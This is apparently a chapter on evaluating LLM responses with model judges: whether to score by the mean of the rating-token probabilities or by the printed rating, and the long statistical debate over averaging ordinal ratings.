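In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) measured how unstable single ratings are. They sampled ten ratings per response from 12 judges at a temperature of 0.7, using responses to 5,000 prompts. With the steadiest judges, 70% to 80% of ratings matched the most common rating for the same response, compared with 40% to 50% for some others.

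Models that always reason before answering also have to be sampled, according to *SLMJury* (2026). Its quick test allowed ten tokens per reply, and these models used all ten on reasoning without reaching a verdict. Its other test allowed 8,192.

### Written reasoning narrows the distribution

When a judge writes an explanation before its rating, the digit probabilities depend on what it wrote. The judge's full distribution is an average over all the explanations $s$ it might have written:

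$$P(k)=\sum_s P(s)\,P(k\mid s).$$

Suppose a judge writes a favourable explanation half the time and then gives a near-certain 4, and otherwise writes a critical explanation and then gives a near-certain 2. The full distribution has a mean of about 3 and a standard deviation of about 1, but any single run gives a mean near 4 or near 2, with almost no spread. Estimating the full mean requires sampling several explanations and averaging the resulting means. Chiang and colleagues describe this option but sample only one explanation by default.

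Wang and colleagues also used one explanation per rating. GPT-4o's average standard deviation fell by more than half, as described earlier, and Llama-3.1-8B's fell from 0.101 to 0.060 of the scale's length on the same benchmark. They argue that following one line of reasoning removes the judge's initial uncertainty. Explanations often reduced accuracy too. When the judges gave scores and the researchers used the mean, results were better without the explanation in 30 of 40 comparisons.

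That result does not settle whether judges should reason. Wang and colleagues tested only short explanations, written by models from 2024 and earlier, so their findings may not apply to models trained to reason at length. And the smaller judges did worse without explanations when they had to choose directly between two answers. The accuracy of Prometheus-2-7B, a model trained for judging, fell from 75.4% to 33.4% on one benchmark.

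### Training a judge with squared error

The usual way to train a judge on scored examples is to minimise cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct token. This loss ignores the order of the ratings. As Chiang and colleagues point out, if the correct rating is 1, putting probability on "5" raises the loss as much as putting the same probability on "2".

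An alternative is to train the model with squared error to output a single number. A dataset such as HelpSteer2, which has several human ratings from 0 to 4 for each of five attributes of a response, can supply the targets. The model then learns the conditional mean directly, without anyone having to read token probabilities. However, a single number doesn't give the rating distribution, so a user can't later use it to compute the share of ratings at 4 or above, or an average that assigns different numbers to the ratings.

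The other approach keeps the digits and applies squared error to their mean. Chiang and colleagues combine this with written reasoning in their method, *TRACT*. For an item $x$, a written explanation $s$ and a training score $y$, the loss is

$$\lambda\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{5}k\,p(k\mid x,s)-y\Big)^2-\log p(s,y\mid x),$$

where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the squared error and is normally 1. The logarithmic term teaches the model to write explanations. It also rewards probability on the digit of the training score. This gives the model some reason to match the actual shares of the ratings, which squared error alone does not.

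*TRACT* trains in two stages. In the first stage, a model learns from explanations written by GPT-4. It then writes its own explanations for the same training items, and the researchers replace its scores with the original ones. In the second stage, a fresh copy of the starting model learns from this new set, because a deployed judge has to base its ratings on its own explanations. The table shows the average correlation with the reference scores on four test sets when the starting model is Mistral-7B.

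| Training | Explanation | Score used | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | Mean | 0.247 |
| Cross-entropy | No | Printed rating | 0.488 |
| Cross-entropy | Yes | Printed rating | 0.557 |
| Squared error on the mean | No | Mean | 0.623 |
| *TRACT* | Yes | Mean | 0.650 |

The first row shows that taking the mean can't produce good scores from a judge whose probabilities are poor. The step from 0.557 to 0.650 changes both the training and the way the score is read, so the loss may not account for all of the gain, although Chiang and colleagues report that going back to cross-entropy made *TRACT* worse. Without the second training stage, the correlation was 0.094 lower, which is no better than ordinary training with explanations.

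*REAL* (2026) builds on this work by using reinforcement learning with a reward that depends on the size of the numerical error. It reports higher correlations than the earlier methods.

### How the mean compares with the printed rating

Wang and colleagues made the most thorough comparison. They tested GPT-4o, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Prometheus-2-7B as judges with three kinds of prompt. The judge either scored one answer from 1 to 9, scored two answers together, or said which of two was better. They ran each prompt with and without an explanation on the four categories of RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts with a preferred and a rejected answer, and on MT-Bench, which has human comparisons of chatbot answers. These are the 120 comparisons mentioned earlier, and the mean won 92 of them. The table shows the accuracy on RewardBench when judges scored one answer at a time, with half credit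 for ties.

| Judge | Explanation | Mode | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | 84.0% | 88.0% |
| GPT-4o | Yes | 85.1% | 87.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | No | 72.2% | 79.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Yes | 69.6% | 72.7% |

Using the mean helps less when the model writes an explanation before its rating, as one would expect if the explanation concentrates the probability on one rating.

The gain can also shrink as models get larger, as it did for the median on Amazon reviews. Lukasik and colleagues asked the same three PaLM-2 models to rate the similarity of 1,500 sentence pairs from 0 to 5, and measured the root mean squared error against human ratings. Replacing the ordinary output with the mean of 16 samples reduced the error from 1.078 to 1.028 for the smallest model, from 0.685 to 0.649 for the middle one, and from 0.628 to 0.610 for the largest.

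Girrbach and colleagues found that using the mean raised average accuracy on pairs of answers by up to five percentage points. But it failed completely with Prometheus-2-7B, which did not follow the instruction to output only a rating, and it worked poorly with Qwen3 14B. When they instead measured correlation with individual ratings, the mean and the plain ten-point rating both did well, with correlations of around 0.6 for the strongest judges.

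Liu and colleagues provide more recent evidence from six small open models. In most of their usable runs, the mean correlated better with human scores than the printed rating did. They also trained a small network to combine the six models' outputs. Averaged over ten combinations of dataset and scale, the network's rank correlation with human scores was 0.263 when it received only the printed ratings, 0.310 with only the means and 0.367 with both. Adding other summaries of the probabilities raised this to 0.378, a difference that could be due to chance.

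The full method, *JudgeMoE*, combines the judges' distributions before taking a mean. For each rating, it raises each judge's probability to a power that reflects that judge's weight for the item, then multiplies the results. Suppose one judge splits its probability evenly between 3 and 4, and another gives 0.9 to 4 and 0.1 to 5. With equal weights, all of the combined probability falls on 4, the only rating to which both judges give any probability, so the score is 4.0. Averaging the two means would give 3.8. However, one poor judge can effectively rule out the correct rating by giving it a probability near zero.

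On the ten original combinations, *JudgeMoE* reached an average correlation of 0.383, compared with 0.304 for the same kind of pooling with equal weights. The best single judge in each case averaged 0.341, which was too close for a firm conclusion, but *JudgeMoE*'s advantage remained when the researchers added six more combinations. A larger judge may still be the better choice, since DeepSeek-V3.2 alone averaged 0.571 and *JudgeMoE* 0.497 in four cases where the researchers compared them.

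### Ties, and what a better ranking proves

Most of the mean's advantage in ranking comes from breaking ties. On pairs the mode didn't tie, it was almost exactly as accurate as the mean. Without explanations, GPT-4o's mode tied 17% of the RewardBench pairs, which each earned half credit. The mean ranked the right answer higher in 72% of those pairs, which adds 0.17 × (72 − 50) = 3.7 points of a total gain of 4.0. For Llama-3.1-8B, the same calculation gives 0.35 × (69 − 50) = 6.7 points of 7.1. These figures are approximate because the benchmark averages its four categories.

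Wang and colleagues tested several other rules for comparing two distributions. These are the RewardBench results without explanations:

| Rule | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Mode | 84.0% | 72.2% |
| Median | 84.6% | 73.6% |
| Mean, rounded to a whole number | 85.2% | 75.0% |
| Mean | 88.0% | 79.3% |
| More likely to get the higher rating | 87.8% | 78.9% |
| Ahead at more percentiles | 87.9% | 79.0% |

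Rounding the mean removes more than half of its advantage because it brings back the ties. But on a scale from 1 to 99, rounding caused ties on only 3% of pairs for GPT-4o, and the rounded mean was nearly as accurate as the exact one (86.5% against 86.7%). The mode still tied 20% of the pairs on that scale, and its accuracy fell to 81.7%.

Ties also affect the main result of *TrustJudge*, which is how often a judge's separate scores for two answers conflict with its choice when it compares them directly. Equal scores count as a conflict whenever the direct comparison has a winner, so any method that breaks ties has an advantage. With Llama-3.1-70B as the judge, the conflict rate was 23.3% for printed ratings and 14.9% for *TrustJudge*. The G-Eval-style weighted sum achieved most of this reduction, with a rate of 15.8%. Closeness to the reference score improved much less. On the five-point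 scale, *TrustJudge*'s score was the closer one in 45% to 57% of cases, depending on the judge.

Wang and colleagues also ran a test that ties do not affect. They took 1,000 responses from HelpSteer2 and measured how far the mode and the mean of a judge's distribution were from the human ratings. With GPT-4o, the root mean squared error for helpfulness was 1.24 points for the mode and 1.19 for the mean on the 0 to 4 scale. With Llama-3.1-8B, it was 1.48 and 1.36. The mean had the lower root mean squared error for both judges on all five attributes. By average absolute error, however, the mean was closer in five of the ten comparisons and the mode in the other five. The mean's advantage therefore depended on squaring the errors, as the theory suggests.

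None of these results shows that the ratings are equally spaced. The last two rules in the table are almost as accurate as the mean, even though they use only the order of the ratings, so replacing 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 with any other increasing numbers would not change their choices. One rule picks the answer more likely to get the higher rating when a rating is drawn at random from each answer's distribution. The other lines up the two distributions from lowest rating to highest and picks the answer that has the higher rating over more of their length.

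When answers tie on their mode, the mean would break many of the ties the same way under any spacing of the ratings. Suppose the judge in our first example rates a second answer, with probabilities of 0.10 on "3", 0.80 on "4" and 0.10 on "5". Both answers have a mode of 4, but the second has 90% of its distribution at 4 or above and 10% at 5, while the first has 56% and 8%. The second answer's mean is higher, and would still be higher if the ratings were numbered 1, 2, 3, 10 and 11.

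The earlier proof that the mean is the best score for ranking does not establish equal spacing either, because it assumes that the penalty for misranking a pair is the difference between its labels. Placing a 5 below a 4 is therefore penalized exactly as much as placing a 2 below a 1. If the labels were replaced by a different set of increasing numbers and the penalties were the differences between those, the same proof would show that the best score is the average of the new numbers.

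## What the mean assumes about the distance between ratings

Squared error penalizes reporting 2 for a rating of 1 as much as reporting 5 for a rating of 4, because neighbouring numbers on the rating form always differ by 1. Whoever wrote the form may never have considered whether these two mistakes are equally bad.

Suppose the form labels the ratings 1 to 5 as harmful, useless, adequate, good and excellent. A team choosing between chatbot answers could reasonably think that the step from harmful to useless matters more than the step from good to excellent. If it thinks the bottom step is twice as large as each of the others, it can *recode* the scale, which means replacing the ratings with other numbers in the same order. Changing 1 to 0 and leaving the rest alone doubles the *gap* between the two lowest ratings. Confusing a 1 with a 2 then gives a squared error of 4, while confusing a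 4 with a 5 still gives 1.

### Which recodings change a comparison

Some recodings make no difference. If every rating $k$ becomes $a+bk$, with $b$ positive, then every gap becomes $b$ times as large and the mean changes in the same way as the ratings:

$$\sum_k p_k(a+bk)=a+b\mu .$$

The difference between two answers' means also becomes $b$ times as large, so the answer with the higher mean still has the higher mean. Every squared error becomes $b^2$ times as large, so the best report is the old one converted to the new scale. One such recoding converts a 1 to 5 scale to a 0 to 100 scale by subtracting 1 and multiplying by 25.

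Other order-preserving recodings stretch some gaps more than others, and these can change the order of the means.

| Numbers for the five ratings | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3.10 | 3.20 | 3.45 | C, B, A |
| 0, 25, 50, 75, 100 | 52.50 | 55.00 | 61.25 | C, B, A |
| 0, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3.10 | 2.90 | 3.45 | C, A, B |
| Square roots of 1 to 5 | 1.75 | 1.71 | 1.85 | C, A, B |
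| 1, 4, 9, 16, 25 | 9.90 | 13.10 | 12.45 | B, C, A |

B leads A by 3.2 to 3.1 on the usual numbers. If the lowest rating is coded as 0 instead of 1, A leads by 3.1 to 2.9, although every rater's choice is the same. A's mean doesn't change because nobody gave A the lowest rating, while 30% of B's raters did, so B's mean falls by 0.30. If the lowest rating is coded as $x$, B's mean is $2.9+0.30x$, which equals A's 3.1 when $x$ is two thirds. A therefore leads when the gap between the two lowest ratings is more than one and a third times the size of the other gaps. Squaring the usual numbers instead widens the gaps at the top of the scale, which puts B ahead of C as well as A. C would stay ahead of A under any recoding that preserves the order of the ratings.

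The best single report for B also changes, from 3.2, a little above "adequate", to 2.9, a little below it. On the new numbers, the expected squared loss is 4.39 for a report of 2.9 and 4.48 for a report of 3.2, so keeping the old report would increase the loss only slightly. But a rule that passes any answer with a mean of at least 3 would pass B on the old numbers and fail it on the new ones.

### Predicting ratings and measuring quality

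Using B's mean of 3.2 to predict the numbers other raters will write doesn't require equal spacing. If 100 new people from the same population rate B, their average will probably fall between 2.9 and 3.5, and anyone can check this by collecting their ratings. The forecast would be just as good if the step from 1 to 2 were ten times as large as the step from 4 to 5, or if the raters had no notion of distance at all. It does depend on which numbers the form uses. If the form had printed 0 instead of 1 next to the lowest description, and the raters had picked the same descriptions, the right forecast would have been 2.9.

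Equal spacing is also harmless when the numbers themselves determine a payoff. If a delivery company pays its couriers a bonus proportional to their average star rating, each extra star is worth the same amount of money.

Someone who reads the means as amounts of quality might conclude that B is better than A, or that C's lead over B (0.25) is two and a half times B's lead over A (0.10). Adding raters can't confirm either conclusion, because it only makes the shares more exact, and the conclusions also depend on the number assigned to each rating. The reinforcement learning schemes described earlier rely on comparisons like the second one, since the sizes of the differences in reward affect what the model learns.

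We can avoid the problem by defining quality as the average rating. This is a case of operationalism, which Williams (2021), in *Levels of measurement and statistical analyses*, describes as the doctrine that an attribute is nothing more than the procedure used to measure it. On that definition, B is better than A because 3.2 is more than 3.1, and recoding the ratings is irrelevant. But most people who read that one chatbot answer is better than another will take this to mean more than a higher average rating, and the definition gives them no reason to believe anything more.

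### The rule about permissible statistics

Statisticians and psychologists have argued about averaging ordinal ratings since the 1940s, and they have often treated the two questions as one. Stevens was responding to a committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science, which had debated for seven years whether human sensation can be measured. Its 19 members were as divided at the end as at the start. Stevens proposed counting any assignment of numbers by a rule as measurement, and then asking what the numbers represent.

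Temperature is measured on an interval scale because a thermometer lets people compare differences. In Williams's example, someone moves a mercury thermometer from a freezer to a fridge and then to a living room. If the mercury expands evenly and rises 10 mm on the first move and 5 mm on the second, the first temperature difference is twice the second. Ratings such as "good" and "adequate" don't allow this comparison, so any numbers in the right order record them equally well.

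Stevens concluded that a statistic is appropriate only if it is unaffected by the choice among equally good sets of numbers. *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) illustrates this with length, which we can record in inches or centimetres. For ordinal data, the median meets this condition but the mean does not. Suppose three raters give 1, 3 and 5, so that the rater who gave the 3 is at both the median and the mean. If we relabel the 1 as 0, the order is unchanged and that rater is still at the median, but the mean falls to 2.67.

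This argument is sound when applied to quality. If the ratings give only an order, the claim that B has higher quality than A depends on a choice of numbers that the ratings don't justify. The argument doesn't apply to a forecast of the digits themselves, because the forecaster has no reason to recode them.

Stevens did not think outlawing the mean would serve any good purpose. He wrote that means of ordinal data are wrong to the extent that the gaps are unequal. For example, if the bottom gap is 1.1 instead of 1, B's mean is 3.17 and B still leads A.

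Later writers were stricter. Jamieson (2004), in *Likert scales*, applied the rule to medical education, where researchers often ask students how far they agree with a statement, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Such a question is a *Likert item*, and a set of them forms a Likert scale, although many people use that name for a single item. Jamieson recommended the median or the mode for such data, along with tests based on ranks, and complained that researchers rarely mention or defend the equal-spacing assumption. Jamieson argued, borrowing from an earlier article, that the average of "fair" and "good" is not "fair-and-a-half", even after someone assigns whole numbers to the words. A useful check, which Jamieson also borrowed, is whether someone who treats a score of 3 as an interval measurement can say what the 3 counts.

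Williams shows that the choice of numbers can affect a statistical test as well as a ranking. Two pet owners say they are "very satisfied" and "moderately satisfied" with life, and two people without pets say they are "moderately dissatisfied" and "very dissatisfied". If these answers are coded 4, 3, 2 and 1, the t test, the usual test for a difference between two means, gives a p-value of 0.106, which is not statistically significant. If they are coded 1002, 1000, 1 and 0, the p-value is below 0.001. The Mann–Whitney test, which uses only ranks, gives a p-value of 0.33 with either set of codes.

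Williams also sets out objections to the rule. Researchers may not want conclusions that hold under every possible coding, and few would care what happens to a result when "moderately satisfied" is coded as 1000. This is a fair reply to the extreme example but less convincing against the coding 0, 2, 3, 4, 5, which many people could defend for ratings that run from harmful to excellent. Researchers don't have to consider every recoding, but they should consider those that a sensible reader might prefer.

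Another objection is that Stevens made it too easy for a scale to count as interval. He required only a procedure for judging whether differences are equal, even if the procedure didn't work well. Williams imagines asking people whether the difference in quality between *Saw IV* and *Maid in Manhattan* is larger than that between *Maid in Manhattan* and *The Godfather*. They would answer, but their answers may not correspond to any real distances. This objection weakens Stevens's classification, but it also makes equal spacing harder to defend, since even raters who say the steps are equal may be wrong.

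### Football numbers

The best-known attack on the rule is a two-page story, *On the Statistical Treatment of Football Numbers* (Lord, 1953). A retired professor who taught students never to average test scores now sells cloth numbers for football shirts from a vending machine. The numbers only identify players, so they don't even have a meaningful order. The first-year team buys 1,600 of them and complains that they are too low. A statistician calculates that the numbers originally in the machine had a mean of 54.3 and a standard deviation of 16.0, while the team's numbers have a mean of 50.3. The standard error for a sample of 1,600 is 16.0 divided by 40, or 0.4, so the team's mean is ten standard errors below the machine's. By Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution, a random sample would be that far out less than 1% of the time, so somebody has probably tampered with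 the machine.

The professor objects that nobody can add football numbers. The statistician replies that they can be added regardless of what they stand for. The professor then draws more than a billion random samples, and only two have means as far from 54.3 as the team's.

Lord was defending the ordinary practice of his field. A year earlier, in *On the Statistical Treatment of Test Scores*, Lord (1952) had tried to dispel what he called a popular "libel" on test scores and the statistical work done with them. The story does show that the mathematics of sampling works whatever the numbers stand for, so the standard error of B's mean is correct whether or not the ratings are equally spaced.

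Zand Scholten and Borsboom (2009), in *A reanalysis of Lord's statistical treatment of football numbers*, point out that the statistician draws a conclusion about the machine, not the players. Lord's example therefore does not establish that the mean measures whatever the numbers were supposed to measure. The numbers only label the players, but the complaint is that the machine gives out low numbers, and the mean measures that well. To show this, they imagine combining two machines by drawing from each in turn. The mean of the combined output is halfway between the two machines' means, much as equal volumes of water at two temperatures mix to the temperature halfway between them. The mean therefore measures a machine's bias on an interval scale, and the statistician has obeyed Stevens's rule.

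The same reasoning applies to ratings. A panel of raters, like the machine, produces digits, and the mean describes them correctly. If two equally large panels have average ratings of 3 and 4, their combined average is 3.5 under any theory of quality. The answer being rated is like a player. Whether a higher average means a better answer depends on how the digits relate to quality, which no sampling test can determine.

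Lord seems to have accepted part of this. According to Zand Scholten and Borsboom, he wrote in a 1954 reply that researchers should use nonparametric statistics, such as rank tests, if they want a conclusion about an ordinal property that is unambiguous and doesn't depend on the scale. Zand Scholten and Borsboom found only three citations of that reply, while nearly everyone in the debate cites the story.

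### Robust tests and summed scores

Later defenders of the mean relied more on evidence. In *Resolving the 50-year debate around using and misusing Likert scales*, Carifio and Perla (2008) answered Jamieson by citing simulations showing that the F-test, a standard test for differences between means, gives reliable results even when the data depart far from its assumptions. They added that rank-based tests are more likely to miss weak effects.

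The argument from robustness concerns how often a test gives a false alarm about the means of the numbers assigned to the ratings, so it can't help us choose between two sets of numbers. Suppose 5,000 people rate A and another 5,000 rate B, and the shares are the same as in our example. With the usual numbers, B's mean is higher by 0.1, or about 4 standard errors. With 1 recoded as 0, A's mean is higher by 0.2, or about 6.5 standard errors. Both differences are highly significant and both tests work as they should, but the first favours B and the second favours A.

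Carifio and Perla also argue that a scale made of many items can be an interval scale even when no single item is. They compare items to atoms and scales to molecules, which have properties that their atoms lack. They recommend using at least eight related items. They claim that experiments have shown that Likert responses produce interval data, but the two studies they cite for this are both by Carifio.

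Williams rejects the argument. Adding up items tends to bring the distribution of scores closer to a bell curve, but it doesn't provide a way to compare differences. For example, if one person answers two items with 1 and 5, and another answers both with 3, each has a total of 6. Recoding 1 as 0 changes the totals to 5 and 6, so the sum depends on the spacing just as the mean does.

Even if Carifio and Perla are right, their argument doesn't cover the usual case, where each rater gives an answer one overall rating. They limit their conclusion to scales with more than one item and say that researchers should very rarely analyse a single item. Averaging twenty people's answers to one question is also different from adding up one person's answers to twenty questions.

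Some statisticians accept that a mean of ordinal data could mislead but argue that it rarely does, because it usually agrees with methods that use only order. Zand Scholten and Borsboom mention this more modest defence without adopting it. The tests of LLM judges described earlier are consistent with it, since two rules based on order alone were almost exactly as accurate as the mean. But those results are averages over thousands of pairs, so they don't show that the mean is safe for a pair like A and B, where one answer has more ratings at both ends of the scale.

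### Why methods based on order don't settle the question

*Ordinal data, metadata, and models*, an essay by a statistician, argues that following Jamieson's advice to use the median or rank tests doesn't avoid assumptions about distances. The essay uses a joking New Zealand health scale with the levels "above average", "average", "a bit average", "pretty average" and "pretty bloody average", from best to worst. Suppose a treatment leaves fewer people at the lowest level and fewer at "average" or better, but more at the two levels in between. Whether it has helped depends on how bad the lowest level is compared with the others, so knowing the order of the levels isn't enough to order the distributions.

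The essay adds a mathematical result that if a rule puts all possible distributions in a consistent order, and small changes in a distribution have only small effects, then the rule is equivalent to giving each distribution a single number and comparing the numbers. Every such rule therefore involves some trade-off between improvements at different levels. Pairwise rank comparisons, such as the one behind the Mann–Whitney test, avoid a single number, but they can produce cycles in which one distribution beats a second, the second beats a third, and the third beats the first.

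If we draw one rating at random from each of A and B, B's is higher 46% of the time and A's is higher 38.5% of the time, so a rule that picks the more frequent winner chooses B. But this rule gives a 5 against a 4 the same weight as a 4 against a 1. Someone who regards a rating of 1 as a warning of harm has no reason to accept that weighting, and the rule has no way to change it.

So neither side of the dispute can rank A and B from the order of the ratings alone. An advantage of the mean is that its trade-off is visible, so anyone who disagrees with equal gaps can change the numbers and see whether the ranking changes.

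### Ratings as estimates of utility

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022), in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, restate the problem in economic terms. To compare two systems that generate text, people usually rate samples from each, and the system with the higher average wins. In their account, a text's *utility* for a rater is how good the rater perceives it to be, and a system is a *lottery*, a set of possible texts with probabilities. Averaging the ratings is then an attempt to estimate the system's expected utility.

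John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that expected utility describes a person's preferences under four conditions. The person must be able to compare any two lotteries, and their preferences must not be circular. If they rank X above Y and Y above Z, they must find some mixture of X and Z exactly as good as Y. Mixing the same third lottery into both X and Y must not change which they prefer. For someone who meets these conditions, the utilities are fixed except for the choice of $a$ and $b$ in $a+bu$, so they form an interval scale.

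Equal spacing between ratings 1, 2 and 3 means that a rater would be indifferent between a certain 2 and an even chance of a 1 or a 3. If the rater's utilities for these ratings were instead 0, 2 and 3, the gamble would be worth 1.5, less than the 2 from the certain rating, so the rater would turn it down. Someone who ranks B above A by the mean accepts many gambles of this kind on the rater's behalf.

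Ethayarajh and Jurafsky consider it impossible to verify that raters see the steps as equal, though careful wording may encourage them to. They cite a survey of text-generation research by Amidei and colleagues (2019), in which 31 of the 38 papers that used Likert scales treated the ratings as interval data, and only one justified doing so. Standardising each rater's scores by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation does not help, because this is another recoding of the form $a+bk$ and leaves the relative sizes of the gaps unchanged.

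Their other result is more surprising, because it holds even if the gaps are equal. Suppose a rater's utilities run continuously from 0 to 5, and the rater rounds each one up to a whole number. A text with a utility of 2.1 gets a 3, and so does one with a utility of 3.0. Write $\bar u$ for a system's mean utility and $\bar r$ for the mean amount added by rounding. The mean rating is $\bar u+\bar r$, so for two systems X and Y,

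$$\text{difference in mean ratings}=(\bar u_X-\bar u_Y)-(\bar r_Y-\bar r_X).$$

If X is truly better, the first bracket is positive. The ratings put Y first whenever

$$\bar r_Y-\bar r_X>\bar u_X-\bar u_Y,$$

that is, whenever rounding favours Y by more than X's true lead. Suppose every text from X has a utility of 3.0, while half of Y's texts have 2.1 and half have 3.1. X's mean utility is 3.0 and Y's is 2.6. But X's texts all get a 3, and Y's get 3s and 4s in equal numbers, so Y wins by 3.5 to 3.0.

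Rounding adds less than one point to any rating, so it can reverse only a true lead of less than one point, such as B's lead of 0.1 over A. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky note that such small differences are common, since new systems often improve only slightly on old ones. The result shows that a reversal is possible, but not how often one happens. If both systems produce texts spread fairly evenly over several ratings, rounding will add about half a point to each system's mean, and most of the effect will cancel.

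They recommend a continuous scale, such as 0 to 100, instead of five points. That makes the rounding much smaller, but it doesn't guarantee equal spacing, because a rater may still see the step from 10 to 20 as larger than the step from 80 to 90.

Averaging over several raters assumes that each person's gaps are equal and that everyone uses the scale in the same way. One rater may use only the range from 0 to 10 on a 100-point scale, while another uses only 90 to 100. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky cite a proof that averaging utilities across people is justified if everyone agrees on the best and worst outcomes and gives them the same numbers. Showing raters a perfect and a terrible example may produce this agreement in translation, where the range of correct answers is narrow. It is much harder for stories, which can be excellent in many ways. For B, some of the 1s and 5s could come from people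 who agree about the answer but use the scale differently.

Some preferences don't fit expected utility. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky give the example of a company that can't use a system if it ever produces offensive text. Mixing an offensive system into both X and Y makes both unusable, so a company that preferred X to Y no longer has a preference, which violates the last of the four conditions. If a rating of 1 marks that kind of failure, the company needs a limit on the share of 1s. Recoding 1 as 0 or even −100 isn't enough, because enough 5s can still outweigh it.

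Ethayarajh and Jurafsky also tested the usual method on stories by people and by four sizes of GPT-3, a language model from 2020. They expected raters to prefer each larger model to the next smaller one, which gave three predictions. Based on earlier evidence, they also expected raters to distinguish human writing from the smallest model's but not from the largest's, which gave two more. Average ratings on a five-point scale produced only two of the five expected results, although the tests had enough data to detect differences. The averages also put human writing significantly below the largest model's. When raters instead read samples from two systems and estimated how likely they were to prefer one to the other, the results matched all five predictions. The two methods differ in several ways, including what raters see before they judge, so the experiment can't show how much of the failure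 came from unequal gaps between ratings.

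## Testing whether a comparison survives unequal distances

B's mean is higher than A's on the usual numbers, but lower if we code the bottom rating as 0 instead of 1. C's mean is higher than A's under every coding in the earlier table. Trying codings one at a time can't prove that C's mean is always higher, because there are infinitely many codings. But we can rearrange the formula for the mean and settle the question with four subtractions.

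### The mean as a sum of gaps

Give the five ratings any increasing numbers $v_1$ to $v_5$, and let $g_k$ be the gap between $v_k$ and $v_{k+1}$. Every rater contributes at least $v_1$ to the average. A rater who gives a 2 or above adds the first gap, a rater who gives a 3 or above adds the second gap as well, and so on. The share of raters who add a gap is the exceedance share just above it, so

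$$\text{mean}=v_1+g_1S_2+g_2S_3+g_3S_4+g_4S_5,$$

where $S_k$ is the share of ratings at $k$ or above. With the usual numbers every gap is 1, and B's mean is 1 + 0.70 + 0.65 + 0.45 + 0.40 = 3.2, as before.

When we subtract one answer's mean from another's, the lowest value cancels:

$$\text{mean}_X-\text{mean}_Y=\sum_{k=1}^{4}g_k w_k,\qquad w_k=S^X_{k+1}-S^Y_{k+1}.$$

The gap weights $w_k$ depend only on the ratings people gave, and the gaps depend only on the coding. These are the weights for our three answers:

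| Comparison | Gap 1–2 | Gap 2–3 | Gap 3–4 | Gap 4–5 | Lead with equal gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C minus A | 0 | +0.05 | +0.20 | +0.10 | 0.35 |
| C minus B | +0.30 | +0.30 | −0.05 | −0.30 | 0.25 |
| B minus A | −0.30 | −0.25 | +0.25 | +0.40 | 0.10 |

None of the weights for C minus A is negative. Gaps are always positive, so C has the higher mean under every recoding that keeps the ratings in order. This is called *dominance*, which means that C's exceedance share is at least as high as A's at every point of the scale and higher at one or more.

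If neither distribution dominates, some weights are positive and others negative. We can then reverse the order of the means by widening a gap whose weight favors the distribution with the lower mean, until that term outweighs the rest. So two means keep their order under every recoding exactly when one distribution dominates the other.

With the upper three gaps at 1, B's lead over A is $0.40-0.30\,g_1$, so A overtakes B when the bottom gap is more than a third wider than the others, as found earlier. A also overtakes B if the top gap is less than three quarters as wide as each of the others. B overtakes C only if the top gap is more than 1.83 times as wide as each of the others.

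Dominance can fail by a trivial amount. Suppose 1% of C's ratings moved from 2 to 1. C would no longer dominate A, but A would overtake C only if the gap between 1 and 2 were more than 35 times as wide as each of the others. An LLM judge gives every rating at least a tiny probability, so dominance will often fail this way with judges' distributions. We therefore need to know how large a change in the gaps would reverse a lead, as well as whether any change would.

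### The smallest reversing change

Economists have the same problem with surveys that ask people how satisfied they are with their lives. Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, measure how far a coding departs from equal spacing and call the result its cost. Rescale the gaps so that they average 1. On a scale with $K$ points, the cost is

$$\text{cost}=\frac{\text{standard deviation of the gaps}}{\sqrt{K-2}} .$$

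The denominator is the largest standard deviation the gaps can have, which occurs when one gap takes up the whole scale and the others are zero. The cost is therefore 0 for equal gaps and 1 for a single jump. Mixing 10% of a single jump with 90% of equal spacing gives a cost of 0.1. The coding 0, 2, 3, 4, 5 has rescaled gaps of 1.6, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.8, and a cost of 0.20.

Kaiser and Lepinteur chose this measure from a family that meets five requirements. One is that the measure must rise as the gaps become more unequal. Another is that it must give the same value to the same set of gaps in any order. This is reasonable for someone with no idea which gap is wide, but less reasonable for a team that has labelled its lowest rating "harmful" and so has reason to expect a wide gap at the bottom. Two other measures in the family, one based on the variance and one on a measure of inequality, led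 to the same conclusions about published research.

The cheapest way to reverse a lead is to change all the gaps a little. Write each gap as $1+\delta_k$, where the changes $\delta_k$ add up to zero, and let $\bar w$ and $s$ be the mean and standard deviation of the gap weights. The lead becomes

$$(K-1)\,\bar w+\sum_k \delta_k\,(w_k-\bar w).$$

We want the smallest changes that bring this to zero. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, they are proportional to $w_k-\bar w$, so the gaps that favour the leader most shrink most. Solving for the size of the changes gives

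$$g_k=1-\frac{\bar w\,(w_k-\bar w)}{s^2},\qquad \text{smallest cost}=\frac{|\bar w|}{s\sqrt{K-2}} .$$

These formulas apply as long as none of the resulting gaps is negative. If one is, the smallest change has to be found numerically.

For B minus A, $\bar w$ is 0.025 and $s$ is 0.305. The smallest departure from equal spacing that makes A and B tie is 0.047, with gaps of 1.09, 1.07, 0.94 and 0.90, so the ratings are worth 1, 2.09, 3.16, 4.10 and 5. Widening the bottom gap alone would take a departure of 0.077. C's lead over B is harder to reverse, since the smallest departure that produces a tie is 0.14, with gaps of 0.77, 0.77, 1.11 and 1.35.

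### How evenly people space a scale

Kaiser and Lepinteur ran experiments to find out which costs are realistic. An earlier version of their paper reports a survey of 1,268 British adults, who answered on scales from 0 to 10. The survey estimated the spacing in four ways:

- Participants moved sliders to show how far apart they considered the points of the life-satisfaction scale. Only the 82% who passed a comprehension check took part. The average cost was 0.105, and 42% reported equal spacing.
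- A random half of the participants received an instruction to treat all the steps as equal. Comparing their answers with those of the other half gave a cost of 0.105.
- Participants rated their own height from "extremely short" to "extremely tall", and later gave it in feet and inches. The average height of the people at each rating implied a cost of 0.111.
- The same method applied to body weight gave 0.151.

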